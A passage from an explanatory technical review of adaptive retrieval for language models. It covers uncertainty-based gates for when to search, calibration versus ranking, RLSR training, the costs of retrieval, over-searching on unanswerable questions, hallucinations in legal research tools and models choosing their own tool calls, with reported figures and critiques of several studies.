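*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve. Eight were published pipelines, some of which search repeatedly or compare answers across languages. The other 27 were standard uncertainty estimates, with a small trained classifier to turn each score into a decision. All used Llama 3.1 8B and keyword search over Wikipedia.

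The researchers took 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly need a single fact, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue require several facts in combination. Ten measures covered the quality of the answers, the number of calls to the model and the search engine, and how well each method detected whether the model could answer unaided. These are some of the accuracy results:

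| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 63.6% | 31.8% | 1 |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 61.0% | 37.4% | 1 |
| DRAGIN, a pipeline | 48.0% | 66.6% | 45.6% | 4.1–5.8 |
| Rowen Hybrid, a pipeline | 49.4% | 65.6% | 44.4% | 53–62 |
| Maximum token entropy | 50.6% | 65.0% | 37.6% | 1.2–2.0 |
| Similarity among samples | 51.2% | 64.6% | 37.6% | 1.2–2.0 |

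On single-fact questions, the simple estimates roughly matched the pipelines with a fraction of the calls. The saving is clearest for entropy, because the call counts for sample similarity seem to treat all the samples as one call. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also call the results on multi-fact questions comparable, but this overstates how well the simple methods did on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the best pipelines led by about seven points. That lead probably comes from extra searching rather than better self-knowledge. DRAGIN searched almost three times per question, whereas the simple methods searched at most once. Its signal scored an AUROC of 46% on that dataset, worse than chance at detecting whether the model could answer unaided.

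None of the signals was strong. The five simple estimates that the researchers examined most closely had AUROCs between 57% and 74%. When they trained the classifier on one dataset and used it on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the method became worse at detecting when the model could answer without searching, and it searched more often.

Many of the same researchers then tried to predict when to search without using the model's signals. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) gave a classifier 27 features in seven groups. These include how many people view the Wikipedia pages of the people and places in a question, how often their names appear in a large collection of text, how many facts a knowledge graph holds about them, and whether the question asks for a count or a comparison. The operator can compute most of the features in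 advance, without calling the model.

Marina and colleagues report that on each dataset at least one group of features matched the uncertainty estimates, but often by triggering a search on nearly every question. On SQuAD, the popularity features triggered a search on every question, so their accuracy was the same as that of always searching. TriviaQA is a better test, because always searching lowers accuracy there. The question-type features reached 64.0% accuracy while searching on 29% of questions, compared with 63.6% for never searching, a difference of two questions in 500. Popularity can identify obscure subjects with little computation, but these results give little reason to prefer it when token probabilities are available.

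### Ranking or calibration

Whether a confidence signal needs to be calibrated depends on how the threshold is chosen. Researchers seem to disagree about the need for calibration. Kotte advises operators to calibrate the signal before setting the threshold, and attributes most of the benefit to calibration. Dong, Qin and Shah write that only the signal's ranking matters for threshold policies, and found that recalibrating their signal changed none of their decisions.

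An operator can choose the cut-off by trying every option on past cases and keeping the one that would have cost least. Rescaling the scores without changing their order then leaves every decision the same, as with the halved confidences in the first section, because the operator can rescale the cut-off to match. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy on the answered cases.

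Kotte's own experiment is an example. A small model handled 75,000 photo searches and passed the doubtful ones to a larger model. Kotte converted the margin score into an error probability with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never slopes downwards and so cannot reverse the order of two cases. Kotte then used a set of labelled queries to choose the cut-off that met an accuracy target. The system cost 31% less than using the larger model for everything, and the average gap between predicted and observed error fell from 0.12 to 0.03. The smaller gap did not cause the saving, because the equivalent cut-off on the raw margin would have passed the same queries to the larger model.

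Calibration is essential when the operator computes the threshold from costs, as in Chow's rule. In an example from Subramani and colleagues, a signal assigns 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. Any tuned cut-off between those values would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, but if the costs imply a threshold of 90%, the system would not accept any answer. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) also warns that recalibration can substantially change what a system does at a fixed threshold.

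Changing prices raise the same problem. If reviewers become more expensive, an operator who has kept the labelled cases can retune the cut-off, but this requires estimating the error rate near each possible cut-off, which is calibration. If an error does more harm on some questions than on others, as with the patient on warfarin and the pub argument, no single cut-off suits every question. The operator then needs a probability of error for each case, which is also necessary for calculating the value of a check.

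### Training a model to rank its answers

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. The first section has an example of each case, with a constant signal that was calibrated but useless for selection and halved confidences that selected well without being calibrated. Luo and colleagues conclude that developers who want good selection should train for it directly.

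Their target is the *area under the risk–coverage curve*, or AURC. With the answers sorted from most to least confident, AURC is the average of the error rates for the top one, the top two and so on down to the whole set. The ten answers in the first section, with errors in sixth, eighth and tenth place, have an AURC of 0.108. With all three errors at the bottom it would be 0.065, and a random order would average 0.30.

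The training method, RLSR, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to favour those that earn a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An earlier method, RLCR, also subtracts the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. RLSR instead ranks a whole batch of answers by stated confidence. The answer in place r, counting up from the least confident of N, gains or loses

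1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

depending on whether it is right. In a batch of ten, the least confident answer has a weight of 0.1 and the most confident a weight of 2.93, so a confident mistake loses 29 times as much as a hesitant one.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, with these results on the same kind of question:

| Training reward | AURC (lower is better) | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
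|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

RLCR produced by far the best calibration, while RLSR was best at separating right answers from wrong ones. On questions that the models trained with the three rewards all got right or all got wrong, the RLCR model stated an average confidence of 45% for right answers and 39% for wrong ones, compared with 89% and 52% for the RLSR model. RLSR's lead in separating right from wrong answers was smaller after training on mathematics, with an AURC of 0.24 against 0.26 for RLCR (lower is better).

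Luo and colleagues then simulated a medical deployment with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The three trained models answered between 57% and 59% of the questions correctly. The target was 75% accuracy on the questions a model answered when it could abstain. The researchers set each threshold on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 others. The model trained only on correctness could not reach the target at any threshold. The RLCR model reached it on the first set but fell to 72.2% on the second, where it answered 1.4% of the questions. The RLSR model achieved 78.9% while answering 3.0%.

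Those percentages amount to about 30 right answers out of 38 for RLSR and 13 out of 18 for RLCR, which would have met the target with one more right answer. With so few cases, RLSR's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 64% to 89%. The system would leave 97% of the questions to people. The HotpotQA results are much stronger evidence that training for ranking works.

An operator can get both good ranking and calibrated probabilities by training for ranking first, then fitting a calibration curve on fresh labelled cases. The curve preserves the ranking and provides the probabilities needed to apply a computed threshold.

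### Why doubt may not justify a check

A low confidence signal is evidence of *need*, meaning that the model would probably fail without a check. The operator pays for *benefit*, the amount by which the check improves the result, which can be negative. Need and benefit often differ. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, retrieval improved the answer in 35% of cases, and the models' stated doubt predicted which ones with an AUROC of only 63%. Dong, Qin and Shah found that a low probability for the draft answer helped identify questions where a first passage would be useful, but was little better than chance at showing whether to read five passages rather than one.

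Checking an answer can also increase a model's uncertainty. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) studied a model that grades answers and can search for documents before deciding. Searching raised the model's uncertainty on 14% to 29% of items, depending on the dataset, mostly when the documents were only partly relevant or contradicted each other.

High confidence after a search can also be misleading. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), models answered from a single retrieved passage. The passage did not support 71 of 100 answers for one combination of model and dataset, and 93 of 100 for another, but the models could give those unsupported answers high probabilities. Adding a second passage made the probabilities informative again.

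The right response to doubt depends on its cause:

| Cause | Example | Repeated samples | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | A drug approved last spring | Scattered guesses | Search, or ask an expert |
| Conflicting knowledge | A recommended dose that has changed over the years | Split among a few answers | Reason about dates, or find the current version |
| Several right answers | "Name a drug that interacts with warfarin" | Varied but right | Answer |
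| Ambiguous question | "Can I take it with my other tablets?" | Possibly consistent, but about the wrong drug | Ask the user |

Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, illustrate the first two causes with football. A model may never have learned who coaches Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, and reasoning cannot supply the name. For Chelsea, the training data names several successive coaches, and reasoning about dates may help the model choose the current one, but only if the data includes the latest appointment. Otherwise, the model needs a search here too. Dey and colleagues propose two classifiers on hidden states, one to estimate how often a fact appeared in training and the other to estimate how evenly its competing versions were spread. Their preliminary experiment used ordinary uncertainty scores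 to trigger retrieval, so it did not test this way of separating the two causes.

Existing signals that a model may be wrong do poorly when its uncertainty has mixed causes. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 signals on five models, using three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. It used a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Every signal did best on the single-answer questions. When several answers were right, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and the score for stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

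When a question has several right answers, these signals overestimate uncertainty, because the model's samples differ even though all may be correct. They underestimate it when the question is ambiguous, because the model may interpret the question the same way each time and give consistent answers. The second error is more dangerous for a checking policy, because a low uncertainty estimate won't trigger a check.

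*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) adds another cause, the randomness of sampling, which calls for different sampling settings rather than a check.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could tell to some extent whether a question was ambiguous when asked directly, but rarely sought clarification when told to answer it. Supplying retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

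## When retrieval helps, harms or wastes money

Retrieval is worth paying for only if it changes answers, and it can make them better or worse. The *rescue rate* is the share of all cases in which retrieval turns a wrong answer right, and the *harm rate* is the share of all cases in which it turns a right answer wrong.

Every case is either right both with and without retrieval, wrong both ways, rescued or harmed. Accuracy without retrieval counts the cases that are right both ways plus the harmed ones. Accuracy with retrieval counts the cases that are right both ways plus the rescued ones. Subtracting one from the other removes the cases that are right both ways and leaves

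accuracy with retrieval = accuracy without it + rescue rate − harm rate

In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah measured how often retrieval rescued or harmed the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on TriviaQA questions. In one version, each question came with a small pool of candidate passages that usually contained the answer. Reading the best five raised accuracy from 54.1% to 84.1%, with 33.7% of the questions rescued and 3.7% harmed. In the other version, the system had to search an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose only to 55.5%, with 14.7% rescued and 13.2% harmed.

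Retrieval from Wikipedia changed the outcome for 28% of the questions, but it barely changed overall accuracy because it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. A perfect rule that searched only when searching helped would have reached 68.8% accuracy. With the pools, the same rule would have beaten constant retrieval by only 3.7 points.

In general, a perfect rule for when to retrieve is more accurate than the better of "always retrieve" and "never retrieve" by the smaller of the rescue rate and the harm rate. Its accuracy equals accuracy without retrieval plus the rescue rate, and also accuracy with retrieval plus the harm rate. Subtracting the higher of those two accuracies therefore leaves the smaller rate. If retrieval almost never does harm, an operator who can afford it should retrieve every time.

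### From popularity rules to uncertainty gates

Researchers have tried several ways to capture some of that gain. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when the subject of a question is obscure, as measured by views of its Wikipedia page. FLARE, which Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues published the same year, triggers searches while the model is writing. If any token in the model's draft of its next sentence has a low probability, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence. Self-RAG, by Akari Asai and colleagues, trains the model to write special tokens that trigger a search and grade the passages it returns. Adaptive-RAG, by Soyeong Jeong and colleagues, trains a separate classifier to estimate how complex a question is and choose between no search, one search and several.

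Later designs mostly refine the trigger for retrieval. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* that by the time a single token looks doubtful, an earlier error may already have spread through the answer. Their method tracks entropy from token to token and searches when entropy starts to rise.

TARG, a gate from Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, needs no training and decides only once:

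1. The model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer without any documents.
2. For each token, the system takes the gap g between the scores of the two likeliest candidates. (These are *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.)
3. It turns each gap into an uncertainty, e^(−g/3), which is 1 for a tie and approaches 0 as the gap widens.
4. It averages the 20 uncertainties.
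5. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system fetches five passages and the model answers with them in its prompt. Otherwise the model answers unaided.

The operator sets the threshold by running the gate on past questions. To search on 15% of questions, for example, the operator picks the value that 15% of the past scores exceed.

Suppose 18 of the 20 tokens have a gap of 9, which gives each an uncertainty of 0.05, and the other two are near-ties with a gap of 0.5, which gives each an uncertainty of 0.85. The average uncertainty is 0.13, which is below 0.15, one of the thresholds that Wang and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-7B. At that threshold, the gate would not trigger a search, even if the two near-tied tokens were the whole answer.

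Wang and colleagues tested TARG with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, searching Wikipedia. On TriviaQA, Llama scored 80.8% when it never searched, 67.6% when it always searched and 83.8% when TARG's gate decided whether to search. The 13-point drop is good evidence that searching for every question did harm in this set-up. The gate's 3-point lead over never searching is much weaker evidence that it chose the right questions. At that setting it searched for only about one question in 1,000, which can change accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so the rest of the lead must come from some other difference between the runs.

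Wang and colleagues also counted how often retrieval rescued or harmed the questions that the gate flagged as uncertain. Harms outnumbered rescues in five of six combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on TriviaQA, flagged questions that retrieval would harm made up 15.2% of the total, and those it would rescue made up 2.6%. The gate did find doubtful answers, but using this retriever on them usually lowered accuracy. The threshold also needs tuning for each kind of question. Thresholds tuned on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave accuracies 5.4 to 15.4 points lower on two other datasets than thresholds tuned on those datasets.

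Checking for doubt repeatedly did not help on these short questions. At one threshold, recomputing the score throughout the answer increased the share of questions on which the system searched from 6% to 88%, and the time per question from 4 seconds to about 21. Accuracy stayed almost the same.

### Searching in the middle of reasoning

For a short factual answer, it is enough to decide once, at the start, whether to retrieve. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers, and the need for a missing fact may become clear only halfway through. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system for this case called REALM-Retrieve. A small classifier divides the working into steps of about 127 tokens. After each step, the system computes a doubt score from the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names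 in the step, and, at critical steps, whether alternative continuations agree. A small network, trained with a penalty for each search, then decides whether to search and forms the query. If there is a search, the system pauses the model, inserts the relevant sentences and lets the model continue.

One of their examples asks for the director of the Best Picture winner from the year in which the Berlin Wall came down. The model produced 1989 with little uncertainty and did not search. When it then named *Driving Miss Daisy*, its uncertainty rose enough to trigger a search. A second search found the director. IRCoT, an older method that searches at fixed intervals, made four searches on the same question, some for facts the model could already supply without searching.

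Guo and colleagues compared the methods on MuSiQue's multi-fact questions, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference, and a perfect score is 100.

| When the system searches | F1 | Searches per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.7 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Once, before reasoning | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| At fixed intervals (IRCoT) | 65.4 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
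| REALM-Retrieve with random doubt scores | 62.7 | 1.8 | Not given |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

The version with random scores made as many searches as the full system but scored 8.5 points lower, so the timing of the searches mattered. Badly timed searches can also do harm. Guo and colleagues attribute 31% of the failures to passages that arrived while the model was still exploring strategies, and 18% to passages that contradicted sound reasoning.

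Retrieval is less useful in mathematics, since most problems require reasoning rather than a missing fact. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) let Llama-3.1-8B decide when to search a collection of worked problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 44.2% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 50.6%. The model searched on 39% of the problems, and retrieval helped in 25 cases and hurt in 25.

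By the identity, equal numbers of rescues and harms leave accuracy unchanged, so the 6.4-point gain must have come from problems on which the model never searched, perhaps because the new prompt made it reason more carefully. The model got 63.7% right when it did not search, which Shakya and colleagues read as a sign that it knows when it needs help. But that figure covers only the problems on which it chose not to search, which were probably easier, while the 44.2% covers all the problems. A better comparison would give the model the same prompt but return nothing from its searches.

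### A fairer baseline than five passages every time

Designers of gates often compare them with a system that retrieves five passages for every question. *Know Before You Fetch* is mainly a test of whether that comparison is fair. Dong, Qin and Shah built seven settings of about 2,000 questions each, using TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of queries from the Bing search engine:

| Setting | No passages | One | Two | Five | Rescued by five | Harmed by five |
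|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 54.1% | 77.7% | 81.7% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 23.7% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 14.7% | 30.4% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 18.9% | 2.8% |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.5% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 23.7% | 27.8% | 29.4% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
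| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 57.0% | 59.1% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 34.8% | 29.0% | 31.7% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

With the pools, "always five" uses more passages than necessary. Two passages give most of the accuracy of five on TriviaQA and slightly better accuracy than five on MS MARCO. A gate that reads two passages on average can therefore almost match the baseline with less than half the reading, even if it uses no information about the questions. On Wikipedia, "always five" can be worse than no retrieval. Qwen3-32B answered 68.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly unaided and 61.6% with five passages, so a gate that searched on a random tenth of the questions would beat "always five" by about six points.

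Dong, Qin and Shah instead compared each gate with the best policy that ignores the question. The gates used the average log-probability of the model's unaided answer to choose between no passages, one and five. The policy that ignores the question could use a fixed number of passages every time, or mix two numbers at random, such as one passage for half of the questions and none for the rest. Both had the same cap on the average number of passages. The researchers chose every policy using four-fifths of the questions and scored it on the remaining fifth.

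At a cap of half a passage per question, the gate won in all seven settings, by between 1.0 and 7.5 points. The largest gain was on TriviaQA with the pools. Reading one passage for a random half of the questions would score 65.9% there, midway between 54.1% and 77.7%, and the gate scored about 73%. The advantage of any such gate is

share of questions searched × (average benefit on those questions − average benefit on all questions)

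Here the gate selected half the questions for search and the advantage is 7.5 points, so the benefit on those questions must be 15 points above the average. Since a first passage adds 23.6 points on average, it added about 39 points on the selected half and would have added only about 9 on the other half.

At caps of one passage or more, the gate's gain with the pools almost vanished and never exceeded 1.1 points. When the simple policy could also read two or three passages every time, it beat the gate by 1.3 points on TriviaQA at a cap of two, and by 2.1 points on Natural Questions at a cap of three. Once every question can have a passage, the gate can gain only by avoiding harm or by choosing how many passages to read. Harm is rare with the pools, and the model's confidence hardly predicts how many passages to read. The search engine's similarity scores predicted this better in two of the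 three pool settings, but they are available only after the search.

Retrieval from Wikipedia did plenty of harm that a gate could avoid. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the gate gained about 5 points at caps of one, two and three passages, and a stricter scoring rule gave the same result. For Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions, a gain of 3.5 points at a cap of two passages shrank to 0.6 when only exact matches with the reference counted. The larger model wrote longer answers when given passages, and the lenient rule accepted any answer that contained the right words.

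### Paying for the confidence estimate

Those comparisons counted passages but left out the draft answer that the gate needs for every question. If the draft takes time d, and retrieving and answering takes time r, a gate that skips retrieval for a share s of the questions takes d + (1 − s)r on average. Retrieving every time takes r. The gate is therefore faster only if

s > d/r

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with the pools, a draft took an estimated 107 milliseconds and answering with one passage took 146, including the search. The gate would have to skip retrieval on 73% of the questions to take no longer than always retrieving. Across the seven settings, this break-even share ranged from 73% to 96%. Models take much longer to write tokens than to read them, so drafting is slow and a passage in the prompt adds little time.

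Dong, Qin and Shah repeated the comparison but gave the simple policy as much time as the gate. The table shows the gate's lead in percentage points.

| Setting | Half a passage, same cap | Half a passage, same time | Two passages, same cap | Two passages, same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | +7.5 | −6.1 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | +5.4 | −16.2 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
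| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | +2.1 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | +3.7 | +3.1 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | +2.9 | −2.5 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | +1.2 | +1.1 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

The gate kept its lead only in three Wikipedia settings, where at a cap of two it skipped retrieval for at least 60% of the questions and usually used the draft as the final answer. With the pools, the time spent on drafting would have been enough to retrieve a passage for every question. These timings assume one question at a time and a fast local index. An operator who pays a fee for every search, or waits seconds for a database to respond, has a larger r and may still benefit from limiting searches.

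Sah and colleagues found a similar overhead with newer commercial models. Routing by stated confidence retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving, but used 28.2% more tokens because it needed an extra call. Its average F1 was 48.3, compared with 46.7 for always retrieving and 40.1 for never retrieving. The 1.6-point gain over always retrieving may have little to do with routing. On one dataset, GPT-5.5's stated confidence sent every question to retrieval, which made routing equivalent to always retrieving, yet routing still scored 1.5 points higher. Retrieval also slightly lowered Gemini's and Claude's scores on TriviaQA, so irrelevant passages can still harm newer models.

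An operator can find out which situation applies by answering a sample of questions with and without retrieval and counting the rescues and harms. Dong, Qin and Shah tested a rule that used samples of 400 questions to choose the fastest policy whose accuracy was within a point of the best fixed policy's. With the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pools, the samples nearly always led to the right choice. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where several policies were almost equally good, the chosen policy fell more than a point short on the remaining questions in 56% of trials. Requiring a margin for statistical error reduced this to 10%. When rescues and harms nearly balance, 400 questions are too few unless the rule includes such a margin.

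### Questions that no search can answer

All these tests used questions with known answers. Real users also ask about things nobody knows, and the right response then is to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable one of similar wording and length. The unanswerable questions concern unknown facts (who won the 2030 World Cup), rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay) or leave out something essential (the capital of "Georgia", which could be the country or the American state). Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia.

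To measure the cost, Xie and colleagues define *tokens per correctness* as the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones, where abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct. The cost of one response is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

The weights reflect typical prices. A response that takes 300 written tokens, 4,000 read tokens and two searches costs 300 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,300. If 60% of such responses are correct, the measure is 2,300 / 0.6, or about 3,800.

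| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correctness | 382 | 765 |

Xie and colleagues describe these changes as a 24.0% improvement in answers and a 12.8% decline in abstention. These are relative changes, equal to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. Much of the decline in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average, a small effect to measure with an automated judge that agreed with human graders 84% of the time.

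The finding on token use is firmer. Search doubled the tokens used per correct response while raising overall correctness by only three or four points. Each additional correct response therefore took very roughly 7,000 tokens, many times the average without search. The accuracy of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, jumped with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but token use kept rising and abstention kept falling up to the limit of 19 searches. OpenAI's deep-research version of the same model, which searches at length before it answers, used 38,900 tokens per correct response.

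Search probably makes models less likely to abstain because people write down what they know far more often than they note what nobody knows. On unanswerable questions, only 13–22% of the retrieved documents contained any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when all the relevant documents contained such signs, and at most 20% when all of them seemed to support an answer. Retrieving from a noisy collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia also made each correct response 3.6 times as expensive, with little change in accuracy.

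Telling six of the models that they could abstain raised their abstention rate with search from 50.2% to 60.2%, which more than recovered the average loss. It also lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9% and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. For the patient on warfarin, a confident answer drawn from a page about another drug is much worse than being asked which tablets they mean.

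### What retrieval failed to prevent in legal research

Law is a hard test of retrieval because mistakes are expensive and the documents are unusually well organised. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell research tools that retrieve cases and statutes before a language model answers. Some providers had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions. They registered their plan in advance and graded every response by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

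Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, either not addressing the question or citing no source. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, so retrieval reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) attributes Westlaw's higher rate partly to its longer answers.

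Magesh and colleagues give examples of errors that retrieval failed to prevent:

- Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure.
- Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had discarded in 2022 when it overruled *Casey*.
- Ask Practical Law AI accepted a question's false premise about Justice Ginsburg and the same-sex marriage ruling, which she had in fact joined, and added more false details.

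The abortion example shows why legal retrieval is difficult. Most search systems look for text similar to the question, and an overruled opinion may match perfectly. The right source also depends on the court, the date and any exceptions, and a new question may have no document that settles it. Even with the right document in the prompt, a model may follow a general rule it saw many times in training instead of the exception in the document.

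The products have changed since these tests. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions, but it also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool. One brief shows that such errors still occur, but not how often. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, found that new tests appear slowly and measure different things. In one, law professors generally preferred AI answers to other professors' answers, which does not measure reliability. Another tested whether models could find errors planted in the citations of legal briefs. The rates of 17% and 33% are therefore poor estimates for a tool on sale today, but buyers have no good reason to assume that the current rates are near zero.

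Checking that a cited case exists will not catch most of these mistakes. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the source must also support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings. Looking up a case is enough to expose an invented one, but somebody has to read a real case to find that it has been overruled or decided something else.

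## How well models decide for themselves, and what training changes

The gates described so far decide for the model, but many systems now let the model choose when to call a search tool or a calculator. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested how well seven models make that choice. They ran every question without the tool, with a forced call, and with the decision left to the model. Comparing the first two runs showed what a call would have changed, so the researchers could grade the model's decision in the third.

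Write s₀ for the score on a question without the tool and s₁ for the score with it. The study measures three things:

- A question has *need* if s₀ falls below an acceptable standard.
- The *benefit* of a call, which Wu and colleagues call utility, is s₁ − s₀.
- *Affordability* concerns a budget of K calls. The best use of the budget is to spend it on the K largest positive benefits, and the researchers compare that total with what the model gains from its own first K calls.

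The better an answer already is, the less a search can improve it. An answer that scores 0.9 out of 1 without a search can gain at most 0.1 from one, but it can lose up to 0.9.

The two tools were web search and a calculator, with three tasks for each. In the entity task, the model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other things that ChatGPT users had mentioned. GPT-4o split each paragraph into claims and checked them against the web. The score was the share of claims that were correct. The other two search tasks used real users' questions and short factual questions. The calculator tasks were solving word problems with large numbers, multiplying several numbers together, and squaring numbers with up to 40 digits.

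These are the scores for GPT-5.5, the one commercial model in the study:

| Task | Never call | Always call | Model chooses | Share of questions with a call | Better of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| Users' questions | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 32% | 0.94 |
| Short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 49% | 0.76 |
| Word problems | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 29% | 0.76 |
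| Products | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% | 1.00 |
| Large squares | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

GPT-5.5 used the calculator on two-thirds of the multiplication problems, although it needed help with only about one in a hundred. On the short factual questions, search corrected about 11% of the answers and made about 19% worse. The model searched on 49% of these questions.

The open models differed mainly in how often they searched. On the entity task, Mistral 3.1 never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. Llama 3.2 searched every time. GPT-OSS-120B searched for 30% of the entities and scored 0.72, compared with 0.61 for never searching and 0.76 for always searching.

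Search could also make a good answer worse. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS described the colour and scored 1. With search results in its prompt, it wrote about Coventry City, an English football club that plays in sky blue, and scored 0.58.

### How much of the gap is luck

The last column of the table suggests that GPT-5.5 could gain nine points on the entity task by choosing its searches perfectly. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the column uses the better of two runs and GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1, where the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

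If a search tool returns nothing useful, and a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly with or without it, always searching and never searching would both score 0.80. The chance that at least one of two independent runs is right is 1 − 0.2² = 96%, so an "optimum" that picks the better run for each question would score 0.96. Choosing when to search would seem to add 16 points, even though the tool is useless.

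The effect is smaller when scores are fractions, as they are for entities. If an entity's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, taking the better of two runs adds about 0.56σ. A σ of 0.15 would produce the whole gap. A paragraph with ten independent claims, each 85% likely to be right, would have a σ of about 0.11, which would account for most of the gap. The automated judge also adds some variation. A simple control would be to take the better of two runs without search and subtract the resulting improvement from the gap.

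The open models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in their answers, so the gaps between their scores and the optimum are more believable. GPT-OSS scored 0.72 when it chose for itself whether to search, against an optimum of 0.81. Always searching, which requires no judgment, would have closed nearly half of that gap.

### Need is easier to read than benefit

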